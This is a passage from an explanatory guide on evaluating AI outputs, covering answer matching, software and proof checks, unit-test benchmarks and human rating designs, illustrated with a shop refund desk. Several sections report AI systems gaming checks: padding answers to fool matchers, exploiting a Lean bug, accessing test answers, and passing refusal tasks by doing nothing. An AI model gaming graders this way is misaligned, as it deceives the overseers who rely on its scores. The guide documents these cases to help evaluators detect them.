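Across the 17 models, matching also cost no more in total than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it could cost less with the smaller Llama-4-Scout. This is because models write more when they see options. They typically solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't listed, try again or go through the options one by one. The shop would also have less to prepare, because it would write one reference answer per question and no plausible wrong ones.

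### From exact match to answer matching

A matcher is the most flexible of several ways to compare an answer with a reference. The simpler methods take almost no compute to run, and each makes a different kind of error.

**Exact match** passes only text identical to the reference, so it suits category labels but fails every paraphrase. It almost never passes a wrong answer unless the reference is wrong.

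**Normalised match** removes differences that shouldn't count, such as capital letters and spaces, before comparing answers. It still rejects paraphrases, and it passes wrong answers when the clean-up removes something important. For example, a rule that deletes punctuation turns $1.50 into $150. Raschka advises deciding on the rules before looking at the model's mistakes, because seeing them makes it tempting to add rules that turn failures into passes.

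**Symbolic equivalence**, the rule-based test for mathematics, matches 1/2 with 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) examined three popular checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder set. They typically fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°. Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), one confirmed only 22% of the answers that a large model had marked correct, while a small trained matcher confirmed 79%.

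**Word overlap** gives partial credit for shared words. BLEU, an older measure from machine translation, calculates how much of the output's wording appears in the reference, while ROUGE, an older measure from summarisation, mostly calculates how much of the reference appears in the output. If the reference is "your refund is approved", the reply "your refund is not approved" contains all four words and adds one, so its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/4 and its F1 is 0.89. The reply "we will pay you back" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. Both measures correlate only weakly with human judgement and are now mainly of historical interest for grading answers.

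Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested several of these methods on 384 answers to trivia questions. Their annotators looked up the facts instead of relying on the list of reference answers, so the study also counts correct answers that the list missed.

| Grader | Credit lost by correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
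| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 67% | 7% |
| Reference appears anywhere in the answer | 28% | 6% |
| Answer matching, pass or fail | 20% | 3% |

Answer matching is better than word overlap on both counts, but it still rejects a fifth of correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, found nearly the same pattern. Its matcher rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected. It was often too strict with answers that were correct but not very specific.

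Errors that mostly go one way can distort decisions as well as scores. A pilot by Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence. When answers needed 80% confidence to be accepted, the chosen rule lost 57 correct answers per 100 and stopped only 8 more wrong ones, compared with the unadjusted numbers. The overall harm was much smaller on new questions and could have been due to chance. Still, a shop that automatically sends replies above some level of confidence should not use exact match to set that level.

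Rule-based checkers and small models work well together. Huang and colleagues ran the checker first and sent only the answers it rejected to the model. This recovered about three percentage points of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers that passed were still correct.

### Where matching breaks down

**Some questions have no unique answer without their options.** More than half the multiple-choice questions that Chandak and colleagues considered were unusable without their options, either because they were too vague or because several answers were right. Removing these questions shifted the test towards science and engineering and away from law, psychology and history. The good results for matching therefore apply to questions that have one clear answer without options. Some reported gaps between multiple-choice and open-ended scores are also doubtful, because a model can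 lose points for a reasonable answer if the test drops the options but keeps the vague questions. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) acknowledges a related problem, that a model could lose credit for describing the right event in other words because the reference was the correct option's text.

**The reference list is incomplete.** Feng and colleagues estimate that, in one trivia set, about 30% of the answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong were factually correct, while only 4% of those marked right were wrong. They built a grader that accepts any answer matching the reference and looks up the facts for the rest. Its searches use only the question, so the answer cannot influence them. The grader reduced the credit lost by correct answers from 20% to 8% but raised the credit given to wrong ones from 3% to 7%. Crediting wrong answers may be the worse error for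 the shop, and adding each newly found correct answer to the reference list may be safer.

**A matcher may not follow the reference answer.** In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and asked models to grade against them. On science questions, the grading accuracy of the older GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A refund desk could have the same problem when shop policy differs from common practice. If most shops allow 30 days for returns and this one allows 14, a weak matcher may mark the right answer wrong. The small models that make matching cheap especially need checking, since the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell by 49 points without reasoning and 14 with it.

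**A model may write its answer to fool the matcher.** In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models pad their answers, offer several answers when unsure, or follow the correct answer with a contradictory one. These tricks usually lowered scores, and pass/fail grading was harder to fool than partial credit. However, one 2-billion-parameter matcher gave far higher scores than the others, sometimes passing every answer in a set. The tricks were fixed in advance, and a system trained against a matcher might find better ones.

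**Some answers are easier to check than to match.** Suppose the task is to draw a network in which the shortest route between two points has four steps. Countless networks qualify, and a matcher would need all of them as references. It would also have to recognise the same network drawn with different labels, which can be hard. A short program can measure the shortest route instead. Chandak and colleagues use this example to show the limit of their method. Code is another such case.

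Another reason matching can't evaluate a whole reply to a customer is that the rule doesn't penalize extra information. A draft that correctly says "five working days" and then promises a $50 voucher would pass. The shop can use matching to check particular facts in a reply, but it needs another method for the rest.

### When to keep the options

A closed test is right when the AI's real job is to choose from a list, such as sorting messages into eight categories. Options also make sense when graders cannot agree on free answers. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a test of spotting inconsistencies in scientific papers, kept multiple choice after LLM judges gave the same free answers different scores, ranked the models differently and favoured their own model families. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple choice alongside matching, because a system that scores well only on matching may be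 exploiting the matcher.

One way to keep the options but make them less helpful to the model is to have it reason and answer before it sees them. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice was still a good guide to free-answer performance under that condition, though models that always reason before replying can reason again once the options appear.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead pools the options of several questions about the same text. With five questions and four options each, the model has to assign five answers from a list of 20. The chance of guessing them all falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million, and grading stays exact. On one reading test, pooling lowered the strongest model's score by 3 points and the weakest model's by 24. Pooling still shows the correct answer, so it penalises a model that relies on elimination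 but not one that recognises an answer it could never have produced. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Raman and colleagues, who found the largest gaps among large models.

Pooling can also test whether a model still picks an answer when no correct one is available. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted some of the correct options and allowed "none" as a reply, seven of eight open-weight models still chose an answer for 87% to 100% of the affected questions. An ordinary multiple-choice test would not detect this failure. In a chatbot that handles refunds, it would mean inventing a policy when the shop has none.

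## When can software check the output?

Software can check an output without a reference answer when somebody can state exactly what a good output must do. For example, if a model is asked for a network whose shortest route has four steps, countless answers are correct, and one short program can check any of them. Once such a program is written, each check takes almost no extra work, so the refund desk could check all 10,000 cases a month instead of a sample.

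The weakness is that a program tests one property, and it is easy to read its score as evidence of a broader one.

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Format or schema validation | The output has the required fields and types of value | Whether the values are right |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement matches the original problem |
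| End-state inspection | The records are as they should be after the agent's work | What the agent told the user, and how it reached the result |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the code is easy to maintain |

### Format and schema validation

A schema lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each can hold. A validator can confirm that "quantity" is a whole number, but not that it is the number the customer ordered.

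*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 invented restaurant orders. When the provider's software forced the outputs to fit a schema, every record was valid, but the strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81% of the orders exactly right, and the weakest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2%. In 42% of cases Gemma accepted an order that the restaurant should have refused or queried, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Another model turned "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" into two bowls with avocado.

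Li's scoring was strict, counting a missing default size as an error, and none of these models is near the current frontier. But *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap. Nearly all its models could produce valid records, but the best score for correct values was 83% for text sources and 24% for audio.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved. But somebody still has to translate the original problem into that statement.

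Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined 13 versions of five sets of Lean test problems and found 398 faults that a program could confirm, such as "theorems" with a counterexample. This count is not an error rate, because the versions overlap and half the faults were unsound axioms in a single set.

Bad translations into Lean can lower or raise scores. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translator who overlooks this can turn a true theorem into a false one. Researchers tested two AI provers on 20 problems that were unprovable as written. Neither prover solved any of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. A translation that leaves something out can make a problem too easy. The AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 in a weaker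 form than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the proof turned out to be trivial.

The tool in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses Lean to check the proof and a language model to judge whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. If the model is wrong, it can mislabel what a result means, but it cannot turn an unproved result into a proved one.

### The end state an agent leaves behind

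An agent that books flights or issues refunds changes records in a database. An evaluator can ignore the conversation and compare the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. τ-bench uses this method to test agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers under a written policy. The method suits open-ended tasks because many different conversations can end in the same correct refund.

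The software check also ignores what the agent told the customer. In 477 of the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the final message does not affect the score. An agent could pass by issuing the right refund, even if it told the customer that the shop had refused it.

Requests that the agent should refuse cause a different problem. The correct end state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on the older model GPT-4o passed 35%. Running a do-nothing agent first is an easy way to find out how much of a score can be earned without doing anything. Such tasks remain common in the successor, τ²-bench, and according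 to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), they are the tasks on which outcome scores and behaviour scores differ.

Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to list every end state that counts as success, and to check both the records the agent should have changed and those it should have left alone. Otherwise an agent could refund the right order, cancel another by mistake, and still pass.

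Adding a check on the agent's words can introduce new errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but it failed because the test required the reply to contain "1628". In March 2026, τ²-bench's developers added statements about the conversation to 40 of its shop tasks, for a language model to judge. They also edited some tasks, so *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares scores only within one release.

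### Unit tests, and what maintainers think of code that passes

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. How much a pass shows about the code depends on the inputs. Zhu and colleagues mention relu, a function that returns zero for every negative number. A test that uses only negative inputs would wrongly pass a program that always returns zero.

Coding is the best-measured case of automatic checking, because researchers have compared test results with the judgments of people who maintain the software. Much of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The AI gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests used to check its change. The change passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do.

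In March 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the AI's acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below its test score, compared with 35 points before it.

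Some changes were rejected for style or for not following the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the problem, so the tests had also missed functional errors.

METR cautions that the AI had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and revise. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they covered only a fifth of the problems. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The adjustment is also rough, because maintainers may have recognised human changes that were already in their own project. The result is good evidence that test scores can overstate usefulness, but the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so it does not reliably show how large the gap is today.

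### When the tests reject correct work

Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix with any other name failed.
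- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

An AI can still pass such tests if its training data included the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set because improvements increasingly reflected how much of the set was in a model's training data.

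METR, by contrast, found few correct changes that the tests had rejected. Its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and would have merged one for only one problem. The results differ mainly because the two groups chose their samples differently. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which made its sample more likely to include problems whose tests reject correct work. METR's 27 problems came from a pilot and a later check.

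The two results are compatible. OpenAI's 59.4% is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500, and the Wilson interval for METR's one in 27 runs from about 1% to 18%. METR also asked whether a maintainer would accept the change in front of them, which is a narrower question than OpenAI's, whether the tests could reject some correct change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, which now looks too low.

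OpenAI at first recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, mostly in four ways:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the instructions do not mention.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
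- **Low-coverage tests** let incomplete work pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). Engineers reviewing the same tasks found 249 (34.1%). The engineers were much more likely to notice low-coverage tests, which they chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

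Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorised solutions might explain others.

### Combining tests with a maintainer's rubric

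FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, is meant to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. That is at least 6,000 hours, so automatic checks can take a lot of expert work to build even if they take little effort to run.

Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other programs check that the project still builds and that the change touches only the files it needs to. The AI must also write its own tests, which must fail on the original code to show that they can detect the fault. A language model adapts the reference tests to the AI's choice of names, so that a correct fix does not fail just because it lacks a function called `get_annotation`. For readability and design, a language model grades the change against the maintainer's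 rubric, which carries the same risks as any LLM judge. A change that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero.

One task was to write a new function that would print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was correct, so no test of behaviour would have caught this. A blocker caught it because a later change to where the function sends warnings would affect only the first line.

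Before finalizing a task, its author tested whether a deliberately bad solution could pass and whether a valid solution unlike the reference would fail. Any evaluator can do this without special tools.

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere in the same post, they use the 81% figure for all misclassifications, including correct solutions that fail. Outsiders cannot easily check which is correct because the tasks are private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition also has a commercial interest because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) uses a FrontierCode score to advertise its own model.

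In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and more requirements that a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. All eight models in its comparison scored lower:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

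Cognition's own model lost more than half its score, which is some evidence that the company did not tilt the new version in its favour. It is less clear that the benchmark matches what maintainers do in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers found edge cases that the merged code handled badly. FrontierCode's standard may therefore be closer to what maintainers would want if they had 40 hours to think than to what they normally accept.

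### Optimising against a check

A check becomes less informative once a system starts working to pass it. Suppose half of the refund AI's drafts are good, and an automatic grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60. The grader passes 45 of every 50 good drafts and 20 of every 50 bad ones, so the pass rate is 65%. If the shop then tells the AI to rewrite each reply until it passes, the pass rate rises to 100%, but only 45 of every 65 passing drafts are good, or 69%. The share of good replies has risen by 19 percentage points while the pass rate has risen by 35, and because every reply now passes, the shop can't use the score to detect the 31% that are bad.

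Training makes this worse, because the system's behaviour also shifts towards whatever the grader wrongly passes. The specificity of 0.60 was measured on ordinary bad drafts, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for bad drafts that training has selected because they pass. Even proof checkers can wrongly pass an output. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear to succeed without being properly checked, and at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

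Faults in the software around a check can also produce false gains. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote an AI grader's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. One rewrite broke the grader, and it stopped producing ratings. The surrounding program replaced each missing rating with 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the experts' average than the working grader's ratings had been. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the broken version. In another of Wahi's cases, agents with a true pass rate of 68% scored 100% because they could access the answers during the test.

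The test program should count a missing or unreadable result as a failure and never fill it in. The system under test should have no access to the answers or the scoring code. The evaluator should also keep some cases out of the optimisation and have a person read a sample of passing outputs. If the pass rate rises but that sample doesn't improve, the check is becoming a less reliable measure of quality. Wahi adds test cases that no system could pass legitimately, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

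### What the refund desk can check by program

The refund desk has order and payment records and a written policy, which is enough to check a good deal automatically.

| Output | What a program can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| **Category** | The label is one of the eight | Whether it is the right one |
| **Reply** | The order number, amount and dates match the records | Whether the reply answers the question, or is polite |
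| **Decision** | The order exists, the request falls within the 14-day window, and the refund is no more than the customer paid | Whether the mug in the photograph was broken on arrival |
| **End state** | An approved customer received one payment of the right amount, and no other order changed | Whether the shop should have approved the refund |

As Li advises for restaurant orders, the shop should run the checks on the decision before any money moves and send any decision that fails to an employee instead of letting software repair it. The shop should also test a rule such as the 14-day window with one request on day 14 and one on day 15, because a program with the wrong limit would still treat most requests correctly.

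If 60 of 200 test cases should be denied, an AI that does nothing leaves the payment records correct in those 60 and scores 30%. The shop should therefore report approvals and denials separately, and require the AI to record its decision and the policy rule behind each denial. A program can then confirm that the rule exists and that the dates and amounts fit it. If the rule depends on whether the customer caused the damage, a person still has to look at the photograph.

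## When does human judgement count as ground truth for free-form text?

No program can reliably judge whether a reply from the refund desk is polite or answers the customer's question, so a person has to read it. Evaluators usually treat that person's verdict as ground truth. A table in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* compares methods by their correlation with human labels. It gives human evaluation a 1.0 because human labels are the baseline, but a second group of people reading the same texts would not correlate perfectly with the first.

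Research papers often leave out the information readers need to work out how far apart two such groups would be. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts. The typical paper used three raters and 170 texts. Only about half the papers described the instructions to raters, and only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed.

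### Five ways to ask for a verdict

Of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, 26% used pass/fail questions, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% Likert scales (such as 1 to 5) and 21% other numeric scales. Raters answer different questions under these designs, and the results have different uses.

| Design | What the rater decides | What the result is good for | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass or fail** | Could the shop send this reply? | Measuring an error rate, deciding whether to launch | One reading, one decision |
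| **Rating scale** | How good is it, from 1 to 5? | Following an average over time | One reading, and some hesitation between neighbouring points |
| **Pairwise preference** | Which of these two replies is better? | Ranking systems or prompts | Two readings for one verdict |
| **Itemised rubric** | Does it meet each requirement on the list? | Finding out which requirement fails | One reading and a decision per item, after somebody has written the list |
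| **Error spans** | Which words are wrong, and how badly? | Repairing the system | One slow reading, with marking |

People use rating scales differently. If Ben gives every reply one point more than Ana does, they agree completely about which replies are better, but their scores never match. Asking which of two replies is better removes that difference. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the artistic quality of images by scoring them one at a time and by comparing pairs. They agreed more on the comparisons in at least 14 of 15 groups of judgements, and the gain was largest for vague qualities such as overall merit and smallest for colour. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also found higher agreement when raters saw two translations side by side. However, raters who only ranked the translations, without marking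 errors, declared more ties and so missed some small differences.

Asking people for more detail can add little time, because reading takes up most of it. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed people choosing between two long answers. Choosing alone took 419 seconds on average. Choosing and also highlighting the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons, took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

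Detailed ratings become expensive when they require special training. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), an older study of translation, raters marked each error as minor or major and then gave an overall score from 0 to 100, which took about 34 seconds per paragraph. Categorizing each error under a standard scheme took about 49 seconds, and the specialists who could do it were paid twice as much per hour.

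An overall score is worth collecting even when raters have already marked the errors. The usual formula for computing a score from marked errors deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error, so a text twice as long with the same density of errors loses twice as many points. At the refund desk, that formula would favour short replies. Kocmi and colleagues found that the raters' own overall scores ranked translation systems more accurately than scores computed from the errors they marked.

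### From preferences to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise verdicts into one number per system. It gives each system a positive strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

It then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose raters at the refund desk compare two systems' replies to 80 customers and prefer A's reply 60 times. The best fit sets s_A / (s_A + s_B) to 0.75, which makes A three times as strong as B. Leaderboards often convert this ratio to the Elo scale from chess, where the gap is 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. With only 80 comparisons, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 295 points.

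The model adds information beyond the win rate only when there are three or more systems. If A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A is six times as strong as C. The model therefore predicts that A will win 6/7 (86%) of its comparisons with C, even if nobody has ever compared them. This assumes that quality is a single scale, so no set of strengths fits if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The evaluator also needs a rule for ties, such as counting each as half a win for both systems.

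Ranking models requires many comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues ranked seven models from 263 human verdicts, or about 12 or 13 for each pair of models. The second-best model was 14 Elo points behind the best, with a 95% interval from 120 points behind to 105 points ahead.

A high rank also doesn't show that a system is good enough to use. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no particular strength means "acceptable". If two replies both promise money that the policy excludes, a rater will pick the more polite one, and the system that wrote it will rise in the ranking. After each comparison, the shop can ask the rater whether each reply passes or fails, which takes little extra time because the rater has already read both. It can also add a good employee's reply to the comparison, so that the ranking includes something of known quality.

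### An expert panel in practice

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *EuroExec*. They recruited 47 people with experience in finance, marketing, business or product management to write questions based on cases they had worked on, which produced 413 questions. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Six models answered, and two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, compared it with the checklist, and ranked the answers. A model "solved" a question if its answer scored at least 3 on average and met at least 60% of the checklist.

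Claude Fable 5 ranked highest. It produced the favourite answer to about half the questions, but it solved only 56.9% of them. On a subset of 33 questions, experts solved 92.4%, and graders preferred their answers to every model's answer 74% of the time.

That gap probably exaggerates the experts' lead. The question writers had to revise each question until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts. The questions were therefore selected to be hard for at least one AI model, but not to be hard for people. The same writers also produced the checklists and the human answers, so they knew what the graders would look for. The preference ranking is less exposed to this second problem because it did not depend directly on the checklist.

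The two experts who graded the same question often disagreed. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so they put about two out of three pairs of answers in the same order. Their scores agreed more on the checklist (a correlation of 0.52) than on the five general qualities (0.29). Grading a specific requirement such as "consult the works council before the dismissals" depends less on taste than rating reasoning from 1 to 5.

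But the ranking of the models was stable. In repeated random samples, 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next. The ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient also ranked the models in almost the same order, although the harshest could not clearly separate the top two. Individual verdicts were noisy, but most of the noise cancelled out over hundreds of questions.

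Kocmi and colleagues found a more extreme case. Two groups of trained specialists marked errors in the same translations under the same scheme. One group found 3.37 errors per segment and the other 0.53, yet their scores put 95% of pairs of translation systems in the same order. People's judgements are therefore much better evidence of which system is better than of how good either one is. This is a problem for the refund desk, which has to know whether a system is good enough before letting it reply to customers unsupervised.

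### What expert panels cannot do

Grading one EuroExec question took an expert about five hours, or 50 minutes for each model's answer. With two experts per question, the 413 questions took over 4,000 hours. Rating costs far less when the texts are shorter and the raters less specialised. The crowd workers who rated single sentences for *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) earned an average of £9.95 an hour. If two people each rated the same 200 refund replies, at two minutes per reply, the shop would pay for about 13 hours. Employees who approve drafts as part of their job produce verdicts at no extra cost, but they work under time pressure and have already seen the AI's suggestion.

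A panel is also hard to repeat. Arnal and colleagues expect that a new group of experts would give different numbers, and that once the original experts are unavailable, it will be infeasible to add newer models without redoing the whole study. Even experts judging work from their own projects can depart from earlier decisions. In METR's study, software maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had once merged. An evaluator who brings in a new panel should therefore include some outputs that the old panel graded. If the new panel scores those lower, its standards are stricter, which alone may explain a fall in the overall score.

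The other limit is the experts' own ability. EuroExec covers situations in which its writers knew what a correct answer had to contain. When an AI works on a problem that its graders could not solve, they may not notice a subtle mistake, and a second expert with the same gap in knowledge won't notice it either. Breaking the work into parts that people can check and giving graders sources and more time help somewhat, but a grader who lacks the necessary knowledge may simply reward fluent writing.

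### Why raters disagree

Human judges may disagree because they were careless, the instructions were unclear, or the text reasonably allows more than one verdict. These causes need different remedies, so the evaluator has to find out which one applies.

Catch items, such as deliberately damaged translations, detect careless raters. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words and checked whether raters scored the damaged version lower. In the design with an overall score, raters did so 86% of the time. Such checks are rare in research. Only 6% of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed filtered their data in any way.

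Another check is to give raters some of the same items twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, and never by more than one. But different raters agreed only weakly about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.37. Since each rater's answers were consistent, the raters must have understood "similar" differently.

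The translation study had the opposite result. Raters' scores correlated at 0.40 with the scores they had given two months earlier, while scores from two separate groups of raters correlated at 0.48. When raters agree with themselves no better than with other raters, much of the disagreement is probably noise, which averaging more ratings will reduce.

Repeating items doesn't show whether raters disagree because the instructions are unclear or because they have reasonable differences of opinion, since someone who misreads an instruction may misread it the same way every time. The evaluator has to check what the instructions leave open. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where nobody has defined the concept. At the refund desk, raters might disagree about "Is the reply correct?" because they can't see the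 order date, and about "Is the reply empathetic?" because no one has said what counts as empathy. The shop can show them the date and replace the second question with "Does the reply acknowledge the customer's problem before stating the policy?"

*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) proposes testing such changes by measuring agreement on each checklist item before and after rewriting it. Higher agreement does not prove that the new wording is better, since the new item may cover something easier and less important. Raters can also agree because they share a starting point. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), an AI marked possible errors before people saw the text. This cut the time per segment from 58 to 52 seconds and raised agreement, but shared marks would tend to raise agreement even if some of them were wrong.

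### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Even careful people with clear instructions sometimes disagree. For example, a brisk two-line reply to an angry customer could seem efficient or cold. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare rating such items by "forced choice", in which the rater picks one option, with rating them by "response set", in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

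The difference matters most when an evaluator uses human ratings to choose an LLM judge. Suppose people rate 100 replies, and both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are reasonable for 40 of them. When forced to choose, people label those 40 "acceptable". Judge A accepts the same labels as people do for every reply but picks "unacceptable" when both are reasonable, so it matches people on only 60 replies. Judge B picks "acceptable" for those 40, as people do, but gets 20 of the clear cases wrong, so it matches them on 80. Forced choice makes B look better, while response sets show that A agrees with people on all 100 replies and B on only 80.

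To see how much this matters on real data, Guerdan and colleagues had nine commercial language models judge items from 11 rating tasks in both formats. The tasks came from existing data sets with at least three human ratings per item, and covered properties such as the fluency and factual consistency of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then chose judges by their agreement with human ratings and measured how well the chosen judges filtered out bad outputs and estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

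An earlier version of the study compared eight judges. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On one of the sentence tasks, the same judge came first on both criteria. These models are now old, so the example is useful mainly for showing how the ranking can change with the criterion.

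The main weakness is that Guerdan and colleagues had only forced-choice ratings from people, so they had to simulate the human response sets. They assumed some probability that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it across the range they had observed in the judges. When that probability was below about 20 to 30%, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of ratings, did almost as well as response sets. The advantage of response sets therefore depends heavily on how often real raters would accept both options, which the researchers didn't measure.

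An evaluator can find out with a fairly small sample. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. Response sets may take raters more thought, since they have to mark every reasonable option. A simpler fix is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or "tie" for comparisons.

### One label or several

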